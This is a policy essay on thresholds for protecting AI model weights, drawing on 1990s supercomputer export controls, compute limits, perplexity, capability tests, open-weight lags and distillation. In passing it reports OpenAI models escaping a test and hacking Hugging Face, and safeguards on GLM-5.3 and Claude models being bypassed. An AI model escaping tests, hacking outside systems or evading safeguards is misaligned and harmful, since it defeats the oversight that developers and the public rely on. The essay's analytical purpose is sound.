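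The main difference from the 1990s is the supply chain. Back then, many companies in many countries could assemble a fast computer from uncontrolled parts. Today Nvidia and a few others design nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so China could not easily build its own machines from freely available processors, as it and India had done in the 1990s.

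Large installations are also hard to hide. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the servers in a data centre with 100,000 of these chips need about 128 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can see such a site, and its owner has to arrange a power supply. But DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can provide. Installations of a few thousand chips are therefore much harder to detect.

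Controlling the hardware also doesn't determine who uses it. A Chinese company can now rent chips in Malaysia or Japan, much as foreign researchers used American laboratory computers over the internet in the 1990s. The 2026 rule makes buyers screen remote users of the chips they import, but a company that rents chips abroad imports none, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

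## 2023 to 2026: training compute as a limit for AI models

Chip limits restrict the machines that train AI models. On 30 October 2023, two weeks after the Commerce Department rewrote its chip test, President Biden set a threshold for the models as well. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president emergency powers over industry.

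A company whose model exceeded the threshold had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. The order set no minimum security standard, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it accurately. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, because officials were concerned about a particular danger.

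The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for three months. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

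The order did not explain the choice of 10²⁶. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. Officials treated the figure as provisional, and the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the reporting conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports at the same threshold. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

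California's legislature used the same compute threshold in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to protect models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Livermore's analysts had used the same phrase about computer limits that ignored clusters.

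### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule went beyond reporting and required export licences. It added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An ECCN is a code used to identify which export restrictions apply to an item. The entry also covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, so a company using those chips could not avoid the control by training abroad.

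The rule sorted destinations into three groups, for chips as well as weights.

| Group | Examples | Chips | Covered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighteen close allies | Japan, Britain, Taiwan | Few restrictions | Licence exception for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Portugal | Limited quantities | Licence needed, refusal generally expected |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Refusal expected | Refusal expected |

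The groups resembled the country tiers of 1996, with some changes. India and Israel moved up from the third of four tiers to the middle group, and Portugal was no longer in the top group.

The Bureau exempted published weights, which a licence could not control because anyone could download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would rise as open models improved. The best open-weight model thus served as the uncontrollable level. The Stanford researchers had wanted officials to recalculate that level every year, whereas the Diffusion rule's definition of controlled models adjusted it automatically.

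The adjustment depended on how officials compared models. DeepSeek's V3, released three weeks before the rule, competed with leading American models. Even if every chip had run at its top 8-bit speed for all 2.8 million chip-hours, training would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Officials would therefore have missed V3 if they compared models by training compute, and to compare abilities they would have needed the tests that the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

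On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to disregard it. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concerned the licensing system and the country groups, and would have applied whatever threshold the rule had used.

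### What covers weights in December 2026

No federal rule now sets a numerical limit for exporting model weights, but the Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Khawam explains that the letter applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide.

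According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the trigger was a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards that could have let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Officials had therefore acted on evidence of a specific danger. The department exempted about a hundred trusted companies and federal agencies on 26 June and lifted the requirement on 30 June, ending an episode that had lasted eighteen days. Mills calls it the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. The Diffusion rule had included such controls earlier, but the government never enforced it.

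Other federal measures stop short of licensing. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for assessing frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in September, would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release, to check whether they could aid cyberattacks or the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In August, two senators introduced four bills on export controls, Chinese AI and foreign espionage (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those in third countries, which limits Chinese companies' ability to rent them as they had been doing. The announcement does not mention model weights.

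Any future US licensing of model weights may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. The question matters most for publishing weights, which the Diffusion rule did not restrict.

The 10²⁶-operation threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of models above it to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law doesn't prescribe a level of protection. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the provider must then give the model and its physical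 infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing the same risk. The AI Act is the closest existing law to a compute threshold for protecting weights.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI models escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

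### Counting operations

Training compute has most of the advantages that kept the CTP formula in use for fifteen years. A developer can estimate it before spending any money, and an auditor can check it against chip purchases, electricity bills and computer logs. Neither measure accounts for how good the software is, so two inspectors with the same records should reach nearly the same figure.

Records of training compute are harder to get than computer specifications were, because computer makers printed those in brochures. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many chips a developer has, but they rarely know how many it used for one model, or for how long. Kaplan (2026), who as Anthropic's chief science officer would have access to the actual figures, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have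 typically been too high.

The 10²⁶ threshold also counts every operation equally, whether it multiplies 8-bit or 64-bit numbers, while CTP and the newer chip ratings adjust for the length of the numbers. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can double the number of operations it performs on the same chips in the same time without producing a model twice as good. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has a reason to use longer numbers.

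### Better algorithms

Training compute has weakened as a measure mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Estimates of the pace vary. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose a model of a certain ability took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025. December 2026 is 23 months later, or 1.92 years, so the same ability now takes:

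10²⁶ ÷ 6^1.92 ≈ 10²⁶ ÷ 31 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, the training run would need about 1,000 H100s for three months instead of 32,000, and would cost about $4.5 million instead of $140 million. It would use about 2.3 million chip-hours, fewer than DeepSeek reported for V3.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a slower pace, a halving every eight months, which gives a factor of about seven over the same period and a requirement of 1.4 × 10²⁵. Such estimates also depend on the starting point. If the first model to reach some level of ability used more compute than it needed, the next models to match it will look very efficient, even if the best methods have improved more slowly. The sixfold figure may therefore overstate progress at the frontier, though it could still describe how fast followers catch up.

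Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's legal definition of a frontier model also counts reinforcement learning. If the figure otherwise follows California's method of counting, some of the world's most capable models fall outside that definition.

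MTOPS limits failed because they covered more and more ordinary machines. Cheaper chips have the same effect on a compute limit, because more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations each year. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let developers reach dangerous abilities in training runs too small to report. Whether officials should raise or lower the limit depends on its purpose. A limit meant to preserve a lead over rivals has to rise as the largest runs grow. To keep covering models with a particular ability, officials would have had to lower the limit from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in less than two years.

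### Ability that arrives later

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, such as correct solutions to math problems. For some years, progress came mostly from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets a chart that OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing little difference in pretraining strength between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

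Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits that account. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

A law can add the operations from both stages, as California's does. But the total doesn't show how the operations were divided, and an operation in one stage may improve a model far more than an operation in the other. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute the second stage used. Anyone who has the weights can also continue training. A thief who steals a model before its developer has finished training it could do some of the remaining reinforcement learning, and the developer's count would not include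 those operations.

Users can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power for each task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the usual practice of comparing models' scores at one fixed level of spending. This works if scores soon level off, but is less useful if they keep climbing. In a hypothetical example, model A solves 40 per cent of tasks and model B solves 30 per cent when each has $10 to spend per task. With $1,000 per task, A solves 45 per cent and B solves 70 per cent. A tester who could spend only $10 per task would apply the stronger protection to A, although B is more capable at the higher budget.

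The effect is large enough to matter for security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that tests with modest spending caps understate what models can do in cyberattacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes further experiments in which higher caps changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Training compute reflects none of this, because it is counted only until training ends. The owner of an AI model can add chips every time it runs, much as owners of the multiprocessors that troubled the Stanford researchers in 1995 could add processor boards after delivery.

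### The case for a first filter

A limit on training compute may still be useful for deciding which models to examine, even if it can't show how dangerous they are. Compute is the only measure available before training starts. Developers can test a model's abilities only after they have trained at least part of it, and by then there are weights that a thief can copy. Secure facilities and vetted staff also take a long time to arrange, so a developer that waits for test results may hold dangerous weights for months without adequate protection.

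The harm a mistake does depends on what the limit triggers. A false alarm under MTOPS limits could lose a company the sale. If crossing a compute limit only triggers testing, a false alarm means the developer runs some unnecessary tests. This favours a low limit, because missing a model that needed testing is a much worse mistake.

The largest amounts of compute also remain scarce and hard to hide. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with more of it can apply the same new algorithms to larger runs. Anthropic's disclosure uses the word "most", so the strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did, and that a developer using the best methods of 2026 would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match the first Fable 5. This is an outsider's informed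 guess, but if it is right, the threshold still covers the models that most need protection.

A compute threshold becomes less selective as it is lowered. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would cover training runs costing a few million dollars, which many companies and some universities can afford, and lowering it again would cover more of them. One remedy is to apply the threshold to developers instead of models. A company's total computing power and research spending change more slowly than the cost of matching a given model, and a threshold based on them would also cover unreleased models still in development. SB 53 does this in part by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a rule would miss a small group that had obtained a better training method or another developer's model weights.

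### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different number on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the calculation uses the probability *p* that it gave to the piece that actually came next. Over *N* pieces:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

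perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave the four correct pieces of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its loss would be 1.03 and its perplexity 2.8, meaning that it was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Both proposals concern the pace of development. A perplexity score could equally well mark the point at which a model's weights need stronger protection, although OpenAI did not propose that use.

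Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms. A developer that finds a more efficient pretraining method gets a lower perplexity from the same number of operations. OpenAI also publicly placed its own models on this scale for the first time. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (the loss in the formula above) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge in models below 0.8.

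These figures span a very narrow range, although the models improved a great deal. If the figures are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct piece of text rose only from 0.37 at GPT-3.5 to 0.45 at a score of 0.8. Small measurement errors could therefore put a model on the wrong side of a limit. Mowshowitz, who thinks perplexity is highly useful, points out that scores vary with the text chosen and with the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that its sample of unseen text was small. Comparing scores between companies would be even harder.

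The chart's larger problem for anyone who wants a security threshold is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though nobody would judge them equally capable. A perplexity limit set in 2023 to cover the models after GPT-4 could have missed GPT-5.2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. GAO had similarly complained that officials could not connect MTOPS to an agreed account of harm.

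Kaplan's reply of 4 December published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. It calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit:

1. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable.
2. Developers could easily game it.
3. A limit on loss would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, where the limit doesn't apply.

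The third is the most serious, because the limit would itself make the measure less accurate. Nvidia had reacted to the 2022 limit on link speeds in much the same way. If developers did their own scoring, a developer facing a limit could also easily make its model look weak by choosing text on which the model scores poorly. Having an outside body keep the test texts secret would prevent the crudest gaming but not the shift to reinforcement learning.

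Kaplan has an interest in the argument, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and a limit could bind one company before the other. But Mowshowitz had made the first objection independently, and OpenAI's own chart supports it. Anthropic has suggested other ways to track progress. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements describe a company's work, so they could not be used to classify individual models.

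### Tests that trigger stronger security

Several developers use a third approach, in which they test a model and set its safeguards according to the results. A clear example is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy then required a higher standard, called ASL-3, for any model able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the standard because it could no longer rule out the possibility from its tests.

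The measures included more than a hundred security controls. One of them limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. The standard aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not attackers with the resources of a leading state. A model could therefore trigger the higher standard and still be vulnerable to theft by the adversaries that worry people who call AI a strategic asset.

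The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied some model abilities to RAND's five security levels. They recommended roughly the third level for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and the fourth for one that could fully automate it. These two triggers are closer to a general-capability threshold than Anthropic's weapons test is, because a model that can do AI research could help its owner acquire many other abilities.

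Developers could also use a combined score as a general trigger. Epoch AI's index, which Anthropic adapted for its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two points stronger succeeds 88 per cent of the time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that this method puts models and tests on one scale, so not every model has to take every test. The score includes the gains from reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses, but it depends on which tests are included and how much computing power the model may use. A higher score also doesn't show what a thief could do with the model.

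Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but they lack much of what made MTOPS workable. They are expensive, they can be run only after at least some of the training, and the company that runs them is usually the one that must pay for extra security. A model may also fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it.

A government can run the tests itself, though this makes the process less open. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities and defining a "covered frontier model". Classified tests are harder to train for, but they also leave developers unable to work out in advance whether a model will be covered. Supercomputer makers had the same complaint about the unpublished terms of 1984.

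## What the supercomputer record implies for protecting model weights

The three premises of the 1995 Stanford study also fit a rule about guarding AI models, if "frontier model" (one of the most capable models of the day) replaces "high-performance computer":

1. Some uses of great importance to national security need a frontier model.
2. Some states of concern could exploit a frontier model's weights if they stole them.
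3. Developers can keep the weights from those states.

Several writers have compared AI policy with older export controls, mostly to discuss what governments let companies sell. Lewis, in *H200*, an essay on selling that chip to China, cites the MTOPS limit as a warning. Lewis argues that buyers got round it by combining chips rated below it, that the government had to keep raising it, and that the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how encryption spread through academic papers and free software until the government had dismantled most of its export controls by 2000. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* draws on CoCom, which delayed adversaries without stopping them. The calculations and conclusions below apply the Stanford premises to weights that someone might steal. They are inferences from published figures, not findings of these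 writers.

### The best open-weight model as the uncontrollable level

Any government can download the best open-weight model, so its capability sets the uncontrollable level, which is the lower bound in the Stanford test. On 3 December 2026 that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. At earlier releases, the lag ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

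The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. American products set the uncontrollable level in the 1990s, so the US government could at least have tried to limit it. A Chinese company sets it now, so it would stay the same even if American developers stopped publishing weights.

Other overall estimates are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine that people had been debating.

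The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and put the lag at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

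Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the test data were public and eight to ten where they were private, possibly because developers train, deliberately or not, on public questions. Gaps of three months overall and six to seven in cybersecurity are reasonable estimates for late 2026, but they could be too short.

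### Uses that need a frontier model

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence on the first premise, because government testers have run open and closed models on the same tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 from July 2026. In one test, models tried to turn 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times.

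Building such attacks therefore required a frontier model in July 2026, but not for long. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview that April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong similar abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which has a stake in how dangerous open models are thought to be, but an outside experiment had a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

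The Stanford researchers identified the next use to protect by asking engineers how slow a computer they could manage with. An equivalent study for AI would give a skilled team a model six or twelve months old and test whether the team could still do the job. Little public evidence of this kind exists outside cybersecurity, and AISI warns against generalizing from its results to other abilities. Some military work doesn't need the newest model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the compute thresholds left out the military's existing uses of commercial models, such as surveillance and targeting.

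Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model, much as clusters made up for slow computers in codebreaking. If Kimi K3 breaks into the simulated network once in ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

This is about what the strongest closed models achieve in one attempt. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that got less far. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But repetition helps only if the weaker model has some chance of success, and Kimi K3 never fully succeeded in the Chrome test. A real defender might also notice the failed attempts.

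### What a thief could do with the weights

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, though not many for a narrow purpose. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Storing each one in a single byte takes 2.8 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

Three ordinary eight-chip servers would have enough memory to hold one copy and run it. Developers of the leading closed models do not disclose their size, but if they are similarly large, almost any government could run one for a small team of hackers or weapons designers. The government would also need engineers who can write the software to run the model, and a state that already runs large open models has them.

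Using stolen weights widely takes far more hardware than using them on a small scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that defenders of chip controls increasingly describe their aim as denying rivals the economy-wide benefits of AI, because the controls will not keep China from building frontier models. Chip controls would also limit how widely a thief could use stolen weights. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect the sale of H200s to help Chinese companies offset their shortage of computing power in the short term, which would make wide use of stolen weights easier.

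The second premise therefore holds for China and, for narrow uses, for much poorer states. If a state can already download a model three months behind the frontier, stealing the best model gains it about three months, or six to seven in cybersecurity, where free models lag further behind. To stay ahead of the best free model, it would have to steal a new copy about four times a year, or about twice a year in cybersecurity. A spy with lasting access to a developer's network is therefore a much greater danger than one who gets in once.

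The gain could be larger if the thief took an unreleased model, because Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had the model for months before that. The gain could be smaller for China if Chinese companies keep their best models private, because the Stanford lower bound counts whatever a country already has.

### Keeping weights from a capable state

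Weights are easier to control than computers by some of the criteria the Stanford researchers used. A handful of companies hold the best models' weights, there are no dealers, and the owner can know about every authorised copy. But a thief can copy weights over a network.

Current protection falls short against the strongest attackers, and Anthropic's 2025 standard did not aim to stop them. A former member of Anthropic's security team made the broader argument in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected developers to move the weights into data centres.

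Better protection will take years. RAND reserves its highest security level, SL5, for defence against the most capable states. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on measures that a developer must plan years in advance, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that protecting know-how against such states might take government support and years of preparation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

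Nevo also warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the best open-weight model affects the third premise as well as the first. Each new release reduces what a thief can gain but also makes theft easier, so developers will need stronger security to keep out the same attackers.

Know-how is even harder to protect than weights because, as RAND notes, developers' methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even if a developer guarded its weights perfectly, others could still obtain the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

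### How long a fixed level stays useful

Suppose a government sets a threshold at the ability of the best closed model on the day of its release, and requires state-grade security for every model at or above that level. The calculation below assumes that:

- open models keep the same lag
- two models with equal scores are equally useful to a thief
- the thief has nothing better than the best open model
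- state-grade security takes two years to build, since the sources say only "years".

| | Overall | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Current lag | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Time until an open model reaches the threshold | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Useful protection, if the developer also held the model for 2 months before release | 5 months | 8.5 months |
| Time between an open model reaching the threshold and the security being ready | 21 months | 17.5 months |

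A developer that waited until it crossed the threshold to start building protections would therefore finish well over a year after anyone could download an equally capable model. Even with a ten-month lag, the longest estimate above, it would finish 14 months after that model's release.

The finished facility could still protect whatever model was then the newest. Each model would need to stay there only until an open model matched it, but the developer would always have a newer one to protect. A capability threshold can therefore help decide which models belong in a secure facility, but models would cross it too late for it to be the signal to start building one.

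Construction has to start from a forecast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Over two years, that is a factor of:

2^(24 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 21

A developer that wanted security ready for models able to do 12-hour tasks would have had to start when the best models could do tasks of about 35 minutes. A request for billions of dollars of precautions would have been hard to justify from what models could do then.

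A developer's computing capacity might give an earlier signal than the ability of its models, because a large data centre takes time to plan and build before its owner can train anything there. The 2023 executive order had a second threshold, for data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

Reviewing AI rules once a year, the minimum that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends, would not solve the problem. With a three-month lag, a threshold set at the frontier each January would be out of date by April.

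### Distillation as the new clustering

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly worked answers from its own R1 model. One of them, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 per cent for R1.

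Distillation, like clustering, gets around a limit with permitted goods. A customer can legally buy each answer, just as a laboratory could buy each workstation, without stealing any weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways around a compute threshold, and finds that no existing framework has an independent technical means of checking. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that such attacks make limits on releasing weights futile.

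That conclusion is too strong. A model trained on another's answers is usually a weaker imitation. DeepSeek's small model came close to R1 on mathematics, which its training concentrated on, but this doesn't show that it matched R1 elsewhere. Developers can also control access to the stronger model by limiting how many questions each account asks, hiding its reasoning, and closing suspicious accounts. The government had no comparable way to intervene once a buyer had a room full of workstations. A cluster could also outperform the fastest machine its owner was allowed to buy, whereas distillation mainly helps a developer catch up with a model that already exists.

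It is uncertain how much open-weight models owe to distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, but Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to sound work on data, algorithms, architecture and training tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and a Chinese company still released a model with similar attack skills about five months later. That model was probably not distilled mainly from Mythos Preview, but it could have been distilled from others, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which AISI saw a comparable jump that April.

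If distillation explains much of open models' progress, guarding weights will not keep them far behind. The remedy would be to restrict who can use the strongest models, but developers would lose sales, as computer makers did under export limits. If better methods explain most of the progress, restricting access would not help much either.

### Four ways to set a threshold

The supercomputer record and the AI rules since 2023 suggest four designs.

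| Design | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of ability | Every model above the chosen level | It covers more and more models that offer a thief nothing new |
| A level tied to the best open-weight model | Only models better than anyone can download | It depends on how officials compare models, and on what foreign developers publish |
| The top few systems, as in 1984 | The lead over rivals | It releases a model because better ones have appeared, not because it has become safe |
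| A list of dangerous uses | Models with particular abilities, whatever their rank | It misses dangers that nobody has listed or tested for |

A fixed level is the easiest to plan for. It would still cover the best models after open ones had passed it, but it would also needlessly cover models weaker than the open ones. Ball makes the same objection to thresholds for frontier models, which in time would reach smaller firms that might be unable to comply.

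A threshold tied to the best open-weight model comes closest to the Stanford test, and the Diffusion rule of January 2025 used one for export licences. In December 2026, such a threshold would release a closed model from protection after about three months if officials compared overall scores, but only after more than six if they compared attack skills. The threshold also jumps whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Other governments could influence it too, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might restrict its companies' future releases. The threshold would then stay the same while Chinese companies improved their private models, and American developers would have to guard some weights that were no better than what China already had.

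A rule for the top few systems adjusts by itself, as the 1984 list did, but the number of systems to cover is hard to choose. According to Mozilla, the top four models on one widely used ranking on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A rule for the top four would have covered only models worth guarding, while a rule for the top ten, about as many as on the 1984 list, would have included at least four that anyone could download. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, whose theft could do the most harm.

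There is still a good argument for following the frontier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that governing the leading models is probably enough, because developers with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. But stronger models would not help against a weapon for which no defence exists.

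A list of dangerous uses can protect a model that ranks low overall but can do one especially harmful thing. An AI version of the list that the Stanford researchers proposed would have added autonomous attack-building in April 2026 and removed it by the end of September, once an open model could do it too. Khlaaf and colleagues criticize policy for concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the expense of military uses already in practice.

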